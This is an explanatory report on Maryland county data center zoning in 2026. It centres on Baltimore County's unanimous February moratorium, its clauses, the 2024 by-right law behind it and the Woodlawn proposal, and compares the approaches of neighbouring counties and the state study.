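# The Baltimore County data center moratorium and the Montgomery County data center hearing of February 2026

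## What a Maryland county can decide about a data center

On 2 February 2026, the council of Baltimore County, which surrounds but does not include the city of Baltimore, voted unanimously to stop issuing data center permits while its Planning Board studied the subject, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. On 24 February, the council of Montgomery County, in the suburbs of Washington, held a public hearing on a bill to create a 15-member study task force and a zoning amendment to keep data centers on industrial land. According to WTOP's *'Coming at us way too fast'*, the common theme of the testimony was a need to slow down.

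Both councils were using the one strong power a Maryland county has over data centers, its control over land use. A county can decide where a data center may be built and what the developer must show before building it. It cannot set electricity prices or run the grid, and many of residents' concerns in early 2026 were about those issues.

### What a data center is, and how large

A data center is a building or group of buildings housing computers that store, process and transmit data, though legal definitions differ slightly. Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), which residents spoke about that February, includes network equipment and "associated infrastructure" in its definition but excludes cable systems. A 2020 state tax law has similar wording but requires "large amounts" of data, without specifying how much.

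Wording this broad catches very different buildings. The planning staff who reviewed the amendment, in Montgomery Planning's *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), put the average data center at about 100,000 square feet, the size of a large grocery store. Many are under 20,000 square feet and serve one local business or a handful. The largest pass a million square feet, as big as a regional shopping mall, and companies build those for AI and for cloud computing, which means storage and processing that customers rent over the internet. (The staff's footnote credits these figures to a Google AI search that drew on a regional planning group's report and an IBM article, so they are rough magnitudes and not a survey.)

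The staff also found at least four data centers already operating in Montgomery County. Two occupy part of an ordinary office building with other tenants. The biggest, in Silver Spring, has 214,000 square feet on about 10 acres. All four are close to homes, and none is in an industrial zone. A "hyperscale" campus, by contrast, is a group of warehouse-sized halls packed with servers, with a large electricity supply and diesel generators for outages.

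Floor area is a poor guide to how much electricity a data center needs, because a hall of AI chips can draw many times the power of an equally large hall of older servers. Developers and officials therefore usually give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), which measure the rate at which the site can draw electricity. Averaged over a year, an American home draws a little more than one kilowatt, so a megawatt is very roughly the demand of 800 homes. The 150 MW data center that a developer had in mind for Woodlawn, in Baltimore County, would at full load draw about as much as 120,000 homes. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, calls even a 300 MW facility "mid-sized". The definition that Montgomery County wrote into law in July 2026 covers only sites with a demand of at least 25 MW (The Banner, 2026), so it excludes server rooms in office buildings.

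Data centers used 4.4 percent of U.S. electricity in 2023, and a Department of Energy report projected that they would use 7 to 12 percent by 2028. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported these figures alongside an 18 percent rise in Maryland's residential electricity prices in the year to October 2025. The figures do not by themselves show that data centers caused the rise.

### Who decides what

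Local zoning is generally the first step for a data center, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment. The elected county council writes the zoning law, which lists the uses allowed in each zone and the standards each use must meet. An appointed Planning Board advises the council on changes to that law, but the council doesn't have to follow the advice. Other officials apply the law to particular projects. A permit office checks plans against the written rules, and in Montgomery County a hearing examiner, somewhat like a judge, rules on uses that need a hearing.

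Other bodies make the decisions about electricity. The Public Service Commission, a state agency, oversees utility companies and the rates they charge households. It also has sole authority to approve power plants, and local zoning cannot override that authority, according to the Maryland Department of Planning's *Solar Facility Siting Guidance*. PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market across Maryland and all or part of a dozen other states, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. The Maryland Association of Counties wrote in *FERC to Address Data Center Interconnection in June* (2026), on its news site Conduit Street, that state law generally keeps counties from regulating where power plants go, but that counties "retain broad authority" over where large power users go.

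The sponsors of Montgomery's zoning amendment accepted this limit. In the letter introducing it, they told colleagues that energy and water use fell outside the zoning ordinance and required action by the state legislature and state agencies. The state had meanwhile been easing its rules for developers. Under a 2024 law that Governor Wes Moore promoted, a data center can install emergency backup generators without first getting a certificate from the Public Service Commission (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report*, 2025).

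This division lets one county make a decision that residents elsewhere may have to pay for. Dave Arndt, a climate campaigner, argued in Route Fifty's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026) that a single county's approval of a very large data center, with the transmission lines and substation it would need, could raise electricity rates across the state. Wala Blegay, a Prince George's County councilwoman, complained to The BayNet (2026), a southern Maryland news site, that counties were writing restrictions "in a vacuum" while developers went from one jurisdiction to the next. Both complaints seem fair. A county that refuses a data center gives up the tax revenue, but its residents remain on the same regional grid as the data centers that other counties and states accept. Refusal therefore protects them from noise, diesel exhaust and an unwanted view much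 more surely than from higher electricity bills.

### Four terms of zoning law

A use is allowed *by right* when the zoning law permits it without a case-by-case hearing or special approval. If the plans meet the written standards, the county must approve them. In Prince George's County, where data centers were allowed by right, a $5 billion project on the 90-acre site of a former mall in Landover won approval in 2024 before most neighbors knew of it, according to The BayNet.

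A *conditional use*, which some counties call a special exception, is a land use that the county allows only after the applicant shows at a public hearing that the project meets set standards. Under Montgomery's proposed amendment, for instance, a developer would have to submit an acoustic engineer's analysis of the noise at the neighbors' property line. The hearing examiner could then approve the project, attach conditions or turn it down.

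A *setback* is the minimum distance between a building and the edge of its lot. A setback of 500 feet, more than one and a half football fields, can leave no room for a building on a small lot. A setback can therefore have the effect of a ban even if the county never formally adopts one.

A *moratorium* is a temporary legal suspension of permits or applications. Suppose a county allows data centers by right and adopts a six-month moratorium on them. Nobody can get a data center permit during those six months, but the moratorium doesn't repeal the by-right law, which applies again when the moratorium ends unless the council has changed it.

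### Where Maryland stood in January 2026

Maryland had few data centers, and few of those were hyperscale. Streetcar Suburbs, a local news outlet, cites a count by the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, of 44 existing data centers in Maryland and 19 under development, compared with 663 existing in Virginia. Virginia has far more by any method of counting, but the exact numbers are less certain. WTOP's *Frederick County Council approves proposal that could lead to more data centers* (2025) reports 17 data centers in Frederick County alone, while a Prince George's County task force reported a month earlier that there was "only one small data center" in Frederick. The two must have been counting different things.

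About 200 of Virginia's data centers are in Loudoun County, just across the Potomac from Montgomery County. Loudoun long allowed them by right in many areas, at first by treating them as offices. *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025), a report by that county's Data Center Task Force, credits them with more than $100 million a year in real property tax and with helping Loudoun cut its homeowners' tax rate by roughly 30 percent over a decade. Maryland's industry groups had this example in mind when they spoke of revenue. But on 18 March 2025 Loudoun's Board of Supervisors ended by-right approval throughout the county, and every new application now needs a hearing. Maryland's counties have therefore cited Loudoun on both sides of the argument.

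Prince George's County, on Washington's eastern side, had copied Loudoun's earlier approach. Its council made data centers a by-right use in 2021, and the zoning ordinance that took effect in April 2022 kept that status in a wide range of zones, some of them rural, agricultural or neighborhood-commercial. Data centers were largely exempt from review, though a project that needed a subdivision plan might still face a hearing before the county's Planning Board. In 2024 the council considered removing the subdivision step as well. Residents objected strongly, and the council shelved the bill and set up the task force instead.

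While the task force was still working, the council adopted a moratorium in a resolution of 16 September 2025. It suspended permits and subdivision plans for 180 days or until new legislation passed, whichever came first, the counties' association reported in Conduit Street's *Prince George's Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Policy Review* (2025). County Executive Aisha Braveboy issued a parallel order to the permit office that was to last through December. On 23 January 2026 she extended it to 30 April because the council needed more time with the task force's report, according to Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 1* (2026). More extensions followed, and by that summer the council had switched to a two-year moratorium, according to The Banner.

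The task force's November 2025 report is friendlier to the industry than the moratorium might suggest. The task force's members came from utilities, developers, building unions, county agencies, and environmental and civic groups. In their letter, the co-chairs take the overall view that the economic and community benefits outweigh the harms, including higher electricity rates. The 14 recommendations are mostly about process and location. The task force wanted every data center to need a special exception, which requires a public hearing. It also wanted tighter limits outside industrial zones, larger setbacks near homes, protection for environmentally sensitive land, and noise rules for generator testing. On energy costs, it recommended that the county "advocate" a surcharge on heavy users.

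Residents' objections to how the county approved data centers help explain the emphasis on hearings. Organizers collected 628 responses on concerns and remedies at the public meetings. Of these, 208 were about the environment and nearly as many, 175, were about governance and planning, including impact studies, community approval, and trust in county leaders.

**Frederick County**, northwest of Montgomery, had gone furthest in writing permanent rules. It started from a 2022 ordinance that allowed data centers by right on industrial land. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater convened a workgroup in June 2023, received its report in March 2024 and then suspended applications by executive order until new legislation was ready. That legislation came in layers:

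- In May 2025 the council confined data centers to industrial zones inside designated growth areas and within two miles of high-voltage lines, as its president described in Young (2025), in *From the Desk of County Councilman Brad Young*.
- Later in 2025 it voted 5–2 to create an overlay zone, an extra layer of rules on top of the ordinary zoning, and to bar data centers from any land outside it. Government Technology's *Frederick County, Md., to Create Special Data Center Zone* gives the terms. The overlay must cover less than 1 percent of the county, about 4,200 acres. A data center may adjoin a residential area only with a 500-foot setback. For each acre of farmland that the county rezones for data centers, the bill calls for the preservation of five others.
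- On 23 December 2025 the council voted, again 5–2, to draw the overlay around some 2,600 acres near Adamstown, the site of a former aluminum plant where a campus was already under construction.

Frederick County's study, pause and rulemaking took about two and a half years from the first workgroup meeting and did not end the dispute. Steve McKay, one of the two council members who opposed the overlay bill, called its setback provision "lousy public policy" because it allowed data centers next to residential land at all. The League of Women Voters of Frederick County objected in its *LWVFC Statement on Frederick County Data Center Development* (2026) that about 800 of the acres were farmland the county's own master plan had marked for preservation. Opponents later gathered more than 15,000 signatures for a referendum, according to Preservation Maryland.

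### The state study

In 2025 the General Assembly passed HB 270, a bill to study the industry statewide, but Moore vetoed it that May. According to Wilson (2025) in The Baltimore Sun, he said such studies had become a "significant financial and staff burden" and had at times delayed prompt action. The legislature overrode the veto on 16 December 2025, by 111–24 in the House and 44–0 in the Senate. Justin Ready, a Republican senator and a sponsor of the bill, wanted a full look at the industry before the state accepted massive investment. Matthew Morgan, a Republican delegate who sided with the governor, answered that the study would not stop a single data center and would only delay decisions about them.

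The law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), divides the analysis of data centers' effects among three bodies. The Department of the Environment was to assess the effects on air quality, water quality and Chesapeake Bay restoration, as well as technologies that might reduce the harm. The Maryland Energy Administration was to assess how much power data centers need, how they would affect supply, infrastructure and ratepayers' costs, and whether the state could still meet its climate targets. The University of Maryland's business school was to assess the effects on revenue, public spending and jobs. Legislative staff were to combine the findings into one report by 1 September 2026.

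The counties had the least expertise of their own on these questions, and the state's report was still seven months away when the Baltimore County Council voted on 2 February. The legislature's analysts had expected the agencies to finish their parts by 30 June 2026, at a cost of up to $502,000, but they had assumed that the law would take effect in July 2025. The veto delayed it by nearly six months.

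## Baltimore County's 2024 zoning law and the Woodlawn proposal

The Baltimore County Council stopped data center permits in February 2026, eighteen months after it had written data centers into the zoning law. It had done so through Bill 54-24, which it passed by six votes to one on 5 August 2024. David Marks, a Republican councilman from Perry Hall on the county's east side, sponsored it. The bill's main purpose was to help the county turn a former power plant into a park.

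### What Bill 54-24 allowed

Baltimore County Council's *Notes to the Agenda* (2024) includes the county auditor's office's summary of Bill 54-24. Like the state's tax law, the bill defined a data center by its handling of "large amounts of data", and it set no threshold for floor area or electricity demand, so the same rules would have applied to one company's server building and a 150 MW campus.

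The bill allowed data centers by right in five zones. Four were for manufacturing: two restricted zones (M.R. and M.L.R.), one for light industry (M.L.) and one for heavy industry (M.H.). The fifth was Resource Conservation 5 (R.C. 5), a rural-residential zone.

The standards were light. A data center had to stand at least 10 feet from any lot or street line, or less if it was joined to a neighboring building with that owner's agreement. Frederick County later required 500 feet beside residential land. The building could be up to 60 feet tall. The developer had to provide one parking space for each employee on the largest shift and plant a landscaped buffer around the building, except where vegetation already grew or planting would conflict with wetland and habitat protections. These special rules overrode any conflicting zoning regulations, including in R.C. 5.

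The BayNet also lists noise restrictions among the law's requirements. The auditor described none, so the council may have added them late. A late amendment, which also passed 6–1, allowed data centers only east of Pulaski Highway (U.S. Route 40) or south of Liberty Road, in the county's southeast and southwest corners. This limit was missing from the July summary and from the version that the Baltimore County Council (2024) issued for the day of the vote, so a resident who relied on the official notes would not have known that the bill treated parts of the county differently.

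### The power plant deal

The C.P. Crane Generating Station was a 400 MW coal plant in Bowleys Quarters, a waterfront community in the Middle River area. It closed in 2018, according to Baltimore County's *Olszewski Celebrates Plans to Preserve 85 Acres of Former C.P. Crane Site*. Forsite Development, a Charlotte company that reuses old industrial land, bought the site in 2021 and demolished the plant the next year. It then proposed 285 townhouses on a dead-end road. The Banner reported that neighbors were already lobbying for a waterfront park and that the townhouse plan made them push harder. On 4 March 2024, the county announced an agreement in principle to buy much of the land (Baltimore County, 2024).

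Forsite wanted to keep part of the Crane site for battery storage, which takes electricity from the grid and returns it later. During the negotiations, Marks proposed zoning changes that would let Forsite keep about 30 acres for the batteries, according to The Banner. The terms of Bill 54-24 closely match the site. The bill required a storage facility to have at least 30 acres and be within half a mile of a transmission line. It also allowed batteries and data centers in the Chesapeake Bay Critical Area, the strip of land along tidal water where the state restricts building. The Crane site is on Seneca Creek, which is tidal.

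Four weeks after passing the bill, the council approved the purchase of 85 acres to add to about 50 that the county already owned. Roughly 33 acres remained privately owned for the batteries, according to *Baltimore County Council approves purchase of C.P. Crane property* (2024), where Marks called it an "extremely complicated project" that had taken two years.

None of this required a rule about data centers, and in January 2026 Marks told The Banner that the reference to them had been unnecessary. "We wanted that land preserved for open space," he said. "No one was thinking about data centers." The dates and the battery provisions support his account of the open space. But his claim that no one was thinking about data centers is hard to take literally, because the bill's title named them before energy storage and its text defined them, set their height and waived any setback between them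 and the batteries. The Banner also reports that some people saw data centers as desirable for economic development. It seems more likely that somebody wanted data centers in the bill and that few council members thought much about how large they might be.

### How the members explained their votes

Julian Jones, a Democrat from Woodstock, said he had followed the council's custom of deferring to the local member on zoning and land use. He told The Banner that when a matter isn't entirely in his own district, he counts on the councilman from the area to take the lead.

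The custom makes sense for a bill about one site or one district, such as Councilman Wade Kach's measure on the same agenda about nursing homes in a rural zone, which the auditor marked as a matter for District 3. But the auditor marked Bill 54-24 as affecting all districts, so members who deferred to Marks because of the Crane site were also letting him set data center policy on the other side of the county.

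Deference explains even less about the vote of Pat Young, the Catonsville Democrat who later sponsored the moratorium. Young's west-side district includes Woodlawn, which is south of Liberty Road, so he was the local member for that part of the bill. His explanation is that he misjudged the scale. "I was thinking, like, a 1990s data center," he told The BayNet. During the moratorium debate, he said that in 2024 members had not pictured the effects on infrastructure, water and power, The Banner reported.

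An older data center in Woodlawn shows how far off that picture was. The Social Security Administration ran it from 1980 until about 2010, and it used 5 MW, according to *Woodlawn Data Center, Baltimore, MD*, a page by Nature Forward, a conservation group critical of the new project. The proposal for the vacant building is for thirty times that amount. Still, the information was available in August 2024, since Frederick County's workgroup had delivered its report five months earlier.

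Izzy Patoka, a Pikesville Democrat, cast the only vote against the bill. When asked about his vote, he told The Banner that people expect council members to be experts on every subject, but they aren't, so they often have to go back and fix legislation. In January 2026 he said he wanted to remove the geographic limits, and that month he and Marks introduced a bill to repeal the 2024 rules altogether.

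These accounts all date from early 2026. By then the law had become an embarrassment and Young, Jones and Patoka were running for county executive, so they had a motive to make the original vote look innocent. But "I followed a colleague" and "I didn't know how big they were" are unflattering things for a candidate to say, which is some reason to believe them.

### A plan without an operator

The council changed its mind over 1500 Woodlawn Drive, an office complex that the Social Security Administration stopped leasing in November 2023. The owner, a partnership called Security Land and Development, proposed a 150 MW data center on 42 acres. The partnership would give five acres to Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the local utility, for a new substation and buy a nearby Rodeway Inn. State Senator Charles Sydnor III said construction could begin as early as June or July 2026, according to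 WCBM's *New data center could be coming to Woodlawn area in Baltimore County*.

The partnership had not named a company to run the data center, but its lawyer, Christopher Mudd, told the council in late January 2026 that it was close to an agreement with one. Nature Forward noted that the owners had no history of building data centers and suggested that they might plan to obtain the permits and sell the site ready to build, a practice known as land entitlement. The group offered this as a guess, and the search for an operator would fit equally well with a plan to keep the land and lease it.

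The Banner reported that nobody had filed for permits for the data center, and a county spokesperson told WCBM that the county had received no development plans. However, the owner had applied for a permit to raze buildings. The spokesperson dated the applications to April and June 2025, while Nature Forward says the owner applied in December 2023 and received approval in March 2024. Nature Forward also counts 16 permits for plumbing and other works at the address. The owner was preparing the property for some change, but a demolition permit doesn't commit anyone to building a data center.

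Sydnor and two state delegates, Sheila Ruth and Aletheia McCaskill, held a public meeting at Woodlawn High School on 3 December 2025. About 100 residents came to oppose the project, some in shirts reading "NO DATA CENTERS". They asked about water, electricity demand, air pollution, noise and home values, and many doubted the promises of jobs and revenue. Kevin Godfrey, a neighbor who grew up in northern Virginia, said he had seen what data centers did there and that it was "not a very good thing", according to WMAR 2 News' *Controversial proposed data center up for debate in Woodlawn*.

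Nobody from Security Land, the developer, attended. Nature Forward lists panelists from its own organization, two other environmental groups, the state office that represents utility customers, and an electricians' union. Mike McHale, the union's business manager, argued for building and said construction would employ about 1,000 people, which he called a "loose guess". Without the developer there, residents could learn a lot about data centers in general but not how much water this one would use or how loud it would be. Ruth told them that the plan did not seem very far along and that they could still influence it.

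In a statement of 23 December, the district's legislators concluded that the potential harm to Woodlawn outweighed the potential benefits, and they called for a countywide moratorium until Baltimore County had a plan for siting data centers. They also wanted data centers kept out of the Chesapeake Bay Critical Area, where Bill 54-24 expressly allowed them. *Woodlawn Says "No" to Data Centers* (Glover, 2025) reports that the legislators had already been talking with Young. Young introduced his moratorium the next month. The council extended it by a year in September 2026, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026), so the Woodlawn proposal still had no route to a permit.

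### The line on the map

Some people at the Woodlawn meeting objected to the 2024 law as well as the project. They argued that by allowing data centers only east of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road, the council had directed them to communities with lower incomes, larger minority populations and more pollution than the rest of the county.

Nature Forward's figures for Woodlawn support the point about race strongly and the point about income more weakly. Between 77 and 79 percent of residents are non-white. Median household income is $82,466, about 10 percent below the county's $91,768, and only around 5 percent of residents live in poverty. Woodlawn qualifies by its racial makeup alone under Maryland's definition of an "underserved" census tract, which covers any tract where at least a quarter of residents have low incomes, at least half are non-white, or at least 15 percent have limited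 English.

The group also reports that the tract beside the site meets the state's definition of "overburdened", which depends on pollution and nearby hazards. It names fine particles, ozone and road traffic as particular concerns. Some of its health figures need careful reading. For example, it writes that 78.7 percent of the population has asthma, but that number is almost certainly a percentile rank, meaning that the tract fares worse than about 79 percent of others. All these figures are for Woodlawn, so the communities east of Pulaski Highway would need their own.

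Even without the clause, the bill would have allowed data centers in the same zones throughout the county, including Woodlawn. The clause limited them to two corners of the county, so after August 2024 people in the north and center no longer had to worry about a data center next door. The clause therefore treated residents unequally, whatever the council intended.

Marks's account of the Crane deal doesn't explain where the line was drawn. The power plant site is east of Pulaski Highway, so a bill written for it had to leave open that side of the county at most. It didn't have to include the land south of Liberty Road, which is on the far side of Baltimore city. The line didn't follow the existing industry either. The Banner, citing the directory Data Center Map, places the county's two small data centers in Nottingham and Owings Mills, both outside the area the clause left open.

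The council may have had a more innocent reason, such as wanting data centers near heavy industry, much of which is in the county's southern corners. But the list of zones already kept them mostly on manufacturing land. The clause could make a difference only on land in the listed zones outside the two corners, where it protected the neighbors. Marks has given a believable explanation of why he wanted a bill, but it doesn't explain why manufacturing land would be suitable for a data center in one part of the county and not in another. That gap does not prove that anyone chose the corners because of who lived there, but the critics object to the law's effect, and their case doesn't require proof of motive.

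The county's planners later took up the objection. According to The Banner (2026), their draft report of July 2026 recommended ending by-right approval everywhere and having an administrative law judge review each data center proposed in an overburdened or underserved community. Proposals in Woodlawn would get this extra review because of the area's demographics and pollution.

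## The Baltimore County moratorium, clause by clause

The county council responded to the Woodlawn opposition with Bill 3-26. Baltimore County Council's *Pending Legislation* gives its official title as "Zoning Regulations – Data Center Study", which does not mention a moratorium. Pat Young introduced the bill in January 2026 with co-sponsors David Marks, who had sponsored the 2024 law, and Izzy Patoka, who had cast the only vote against that law. The Banner reported that all seven council members had added their names to the bill by the night of the vote.

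The bill stopped the county from approving data centers and ordered the Planning Board to study them and report by 1 October. The moratorium consists of several clauses, each closing a gap the others would leave.

### How the bill stops a data center

The bill opens with recitals, the "whereas" paragraphs in which a council gives its reasons, and in them the council described its 2024 law as "light touch". Recitals have no legal force of their own and matter mainly if somebody sues. A developer who challenges a moratorium will often argue that the county acted arbitrarily or singled out one project, and a judge will look for the county's reasons. It is better for the county to show that its rules were inadequate for the buildings developers now propose than that one neighborhood was angry.

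"Light touch" is a fair description of the 2024 law, which allowed a data center of any size to stand 10 feet from its lot line without a hearing. But the phrase gives the council too much credit, because it suggests that members had weighed the matter and chosen to regulate lightly. Young said he had pictured a much smaller kind of building.

**The permit clause** suspends the county's authority to issue data center permits. Data centers were a by-right use in the zones listed in the 2024 law, so the permit office had a duty to approve them, and an applicant it refused could ask a court to order the permit. Suspending the authority removes that duty for as long as the moratorium lasts, which an instruction to staff to go slowly would not have done.

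**The application clause** bars the county from accepting applications for data centers or requests for hearings on them. With only the permit clause, a developer could have filed in February, spent the year in staff review and had a finished application ready when the moratorium ended. If the council was still debating new rules then, the permit office would have had to apply the old ones. The application clause stops new applications from building up during the moratorium, but it would not have been enough alone because it doesn't cover applications the county has already accepted.

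The mention of hearings closes a loophole. A landowner in Baltimore County can petition for a hearing on what the zoning allows on a property, or for a variance, which is permission to depart from a standard such as a height limit. Without it, a developer could have obtained these rulings during the moratorium and needed only the permit when it ended.

**The retroactive clause** makes the law effective from 5 January 2026, four weeks before the vote and most likely the day Young introduced the bill. Without it, a developer who saw the public bill could have used those four weeks to act before the moratorium applied. Nobody seems to have tried this at Woodlawn.

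The clause may have had little legal effect. Under Maryland's vested-rights rule, a developer is generally protected from a zoning change only after obtaining a valid permit and starting visible construction. An application filed on 20 January would therefore have given a developer hardly any protection, even without the clause. Only a developer who could get a permit and break ground within four weeks had something to lose, and a 150 MW project with no operator could not have done that. Still, the clause made it pointless to rush to file and spared the county a dispute over filing dates.

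**The five-vote requirement** meant that any three of the council's seven members could have stopped the bill. The Banner reported in January that the bill needed five votes, one more than a simple majority. The likely reason is that it was to take effect at once, and local governments commonly require more than a bare majority for such laws. In mid-January the bill had three sponsors, and Julian Jones and Mike Ertel both said they were open to it. Their support would have brought it to exactly five votes. The other two members, Todd Crandell and Wade Kach, had not answered the reporter's questions.

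Howard County Council's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026) shows that neighboring counties' bills covered different stages of development. Howard's bill, introduced in May 2026, covered the acceptance, review, approval and "advancement" of development plans, so it would also have stopped staff from working on plans already submitted. Harford County's bill of April 2026 covered site plans, building permits and certificates of occupancy. A finished building can't be used without a certificate of occupancy, so freezing certificates can keep a completed data center from opening. Baltimore County's permit and application clauses apply earlier in the process, which was early enough to cover the Woodlawn proposal.

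The moratorium seems to have left out demolition and battery storage. A permit to demolish an old office building is not a permit for a data center, so the Woodlawn owner could presumably have kept clearing the site. Battery storage was the other subject of the 2024 law, and a separate 2025 bill for "temporary controls" on energy storage is on the Baltimore County Council's list of withdrawn bills. The council had therefore paused the data center part of the 2024 law, which Marks called unnecessary, but not the battery storage part, which the power plant deal had needed.

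### What changed before the vote

The moratorium's maximum length and the deadline for the report did not change between January and February. The council's visible changes expanded the study. In January, The Banner reported that the bill would have the Planning Board review the environmental effects of data centers and recommend regulations, zoning and permit rules. In the enacted version, which the Howard County Council summarized three months later, the study also covered tax revenue, property values, employment and whether the county should require labor agreements.

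Those additions match the complaints of the bill's critics fairly closely. Trade groups had warned about lost revenue and unions about lost jobs. The council added questions about both concerns to the study but did not shorten the moratorium. Asking the board about labor agreements doesn't commit the county to requiring any, but it meant that the unions' interest would be part of the official report as well as the testimony.

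### When the pause would end

The moratorium under Bill 3-26 ends on 1 January 2027 or 90 days after the council receives the Planning Board's report, whichever comes first. Neither the board's public hearing nor the publication of a draft would start the 90-day period.

The two dates coincide if the report arrives on 3 October 2026. If it arrives earlier, the pause ends under the 90-day rule. If it arrives later, the pause ends on the fixed date, and the council has less than 90 days to act on the board's report.

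| Report reaches the council | 90 days later | Pause ends | Days to act on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | 30 August 2026 | 30 August 2026 | 90 |
| 1 July 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 90 |
| 17 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 90 |
| 1 October 2026 (the deadline) | 30 December 2026 | 30 December 2026 | 90 |
| 3 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 90 |
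| 2 November 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 60 |

A report delivered on the deadline would have ended the pause on 30 December, two days before it would have ended anyway. For the rule to make much difference, the board had to finish months ahead of time, but by July it had scheduled its vote on the report for 17 September, The Banner reported. Delivery that same day would have ended the pause 16 days early.

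The 90-day rule therefore gave developers little assurance that the freeze would last only as long as the county needed to study the matter and act. In practice, the freeze would last until the end of the year, or slightly less if the county acted on time. Howard County Council's analysts called it a one-year moratorium, which is nearly accurate, since 5 January 2026 to 1 January 2027 is 361 days.

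The rule also fit badly with the election calendar. The council was about to grow from seven seats to nine, and Young, Jones and Patoka were giving up their seats to run for county executive. The new members would take office in December. If the report came on 1 October, the outgoing council would have had it for October and November, during a campaign, and the incoming council for less than a month. Bill 3-26 took four weeks from its retroactive date to the final vote, even with every member's support. A new council with a long report to read and several contested choices to make could hardly have acted faster.

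The pause was due to end on 30 December whether or not new rules were ready. If the council had passed nothing by then, the suspended 2024 law would have come back into effect. Prince George's County had faced the same problem and repeatedly extended its pause. Harford's bill had no exact end date, which avoids a sudden expiry but leaves landowners with no date to plan around. Baltimore County set a date, and in September 2026 postponed it by a year.

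### The dispute over four months

Christopher Mudd, the lawyer for the Woodlawn developer, asked the council to shorten the moratorium, as did the Maryland Tech Council, other trade organizations and labor unions. According to The Banner, they warned that a long freeze could deter development that might bring jobs and tax revenue. The Tech Council also testified against having any moratorium.

Patoka took up the request and offered an amendment to end the pause on 30 August, about seven months after the vote instead of eleven. "I think it's important that we push ourselves," he told his colleagues, and he wanted the county to move quickly "to add stimulus right here in Baltimore County". The amendment failed five to two.

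Griffin Benton of the Maryland Building Industry Association described data centers to The BayNet (2026) as a way for counties to get "a quick shot of revenue", which the article said could be tens of millions of dollars a year. If a finished data center paid $30 million a year, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the extra four months would cost the county $10 million, provided they delayed the whole project by four months. The delay might be shorter, because the developer had no operator, application or building plans on file, and some of that work could go on during the moratorium.

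A delay also costs a county much less than a refusal. Howard County Council's analysts wrote that a moratorium may "defer" permit fees, transfer taxes and growth in property tax. A county loses that money for good only if the developer gives up or builds elsewhere. The industry's argument therefore depends on the moratorium deterring developers. It has some force, because the Woodlawn developer was, by Mudd's account, close to signing an operator. A company choosing among sites in several states might well drop the one where it could not file an application until 2027.

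But such a company would care at least as much about the rules it would face afterward, and here the 30 August date had a serious weakness. The Planning Board's report was due on 1 October, so unless the board also finished early, the moratorium would have lapsed 32 days before the council received the advice it had imposed the moratorium to wait for. The state's study of data centers was due on 1 September, two days after Patoka's date. A developer could have filed for a by-right use under the 2024 law on 31 August, before either report was due.

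The board would have had to deliver its report by 1 June, four months after the vote, for the moratorium to end on 30 August under the rule the council adopted. Patoka might have answered that a closer deadline would have made the departments work faster. Later events partly support him. The county's task force presented a 51-page draft on 16 July, so the council could have had most of the substance 45 days before his date. But the board set its public hearing for 3 September and its vote for 17 September, both after that date. His schedule would have required an earlier hearing or a decision based on a draft.

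The members who voted the amendment down seem to have left little explanation on the record. Young had made the general case for the bill in January, before Patoka proposed his date. He told The Banner that he wanted decisions based on "actual data, research and what's been seen in other areas", and he called the bill "a conversation starter, not an ender". He also denied that he meant to stop construction permanently. These comments don't address why the moratorium should last eleven months rather than seven. The mismatch between Patoka's date and the report's deadline was a good reason to vote no, whether or not any member cited it.

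The county also had a legal reason to stay near a year. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a case about a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a moratorium does not automatically count as a taking of property for which the government must pay. The justices added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism, though they did not make a year the limit. Bill 3-26 lasted 361 days, but nothing shows that the council chose the length for this reason. The extension of September 2026 took the moratorium past a year, which gives a landowner who wants to sue a somewhat stronger case than the original bill did.

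Patoka's August end date for the moratorium is easier to reconcile with his being the only member to have opposed the 2024 law because he and Marks were also sponsoring a bill to remove data centers from that law. If the bill had passed, the by-right rules would not have returned when the moratorium ended, and the main objection to his date would have been much weaker. He may also have had the election in mind, since unions and business groups were asking for a shorter pause. Young, a rival for the same office, represented the neighborhood that wanted a long one.

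After rejecting the amendment, the council passed the bill unanimously on 2 February. The bill needed five votes, and five members had voted against the shorter pause, so it could have passed without Patoka and the colleague who sided with him.

### The repeal that never passed

The companion measure was Bill 9-26, "Data Centers and Energy Storage Devices – Partial Repeal and Clarification". A partial repeal would have let Marks remove data centers from his 2024 law while keeping the battery rules. The council scheduled a work session for the week after the moratorium vote and a final vote for 17 February.

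The Baltimore County Council lists the bill as withdrawn, under a separate heading from bills that failed or that it tabled, so the members evidently did not vote it down. The list gives no reason. One plausible reason is that the moratorium had made the repeal less urgent, since nobody could get a data center permit in 2026 under either version of the zoning law and the Planning Board was about to recommend a replacement. The draft report of July 2026 is consistent with the withdrawal, because it recommended ending by-right approval, which would have been unnecessary if the council had already repealed it.

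The Banner wrote that under the repeal, county zoning would no longer have addressed where data centers could go. That could mean that data centers were allowed nowhere, or that they were allowed wherever an owner could fit one into another category of use. The answer depends on how the county's zoning law treats a use that it doesn't name.

Baltimore County's zoning rules list the uses permitted in each zone, and a use that is on no list is generally not allowed. The council's bills show how strictly the county applies this rule. In 2025 and the first part of 2026, the council passed separate bills to deal with a lawn treatment company in one business zone, a riding stable in a rural zone and an electric vehicle center in the light-industrial zone. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought unlisted uses were allowed. On this reading, repeal would have left data centers banned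 after the moratorium ended, at least where the county recognized a building as a data center.

But a data center could still qualify as a listed use under another name. The county's two existing data centers are outside the area that the 2024 law opened, so they presumably operate under a broader category or as part of another business. After a repeal, a developer could have asked for a hearing and argued that a data center was an office, a warehouse or light industry. Loudoun County once treated its own data centers as offices. The argument would be easier to make for a few server rooms than for a 150 MW campus with its own substation and rows of diesel generators.

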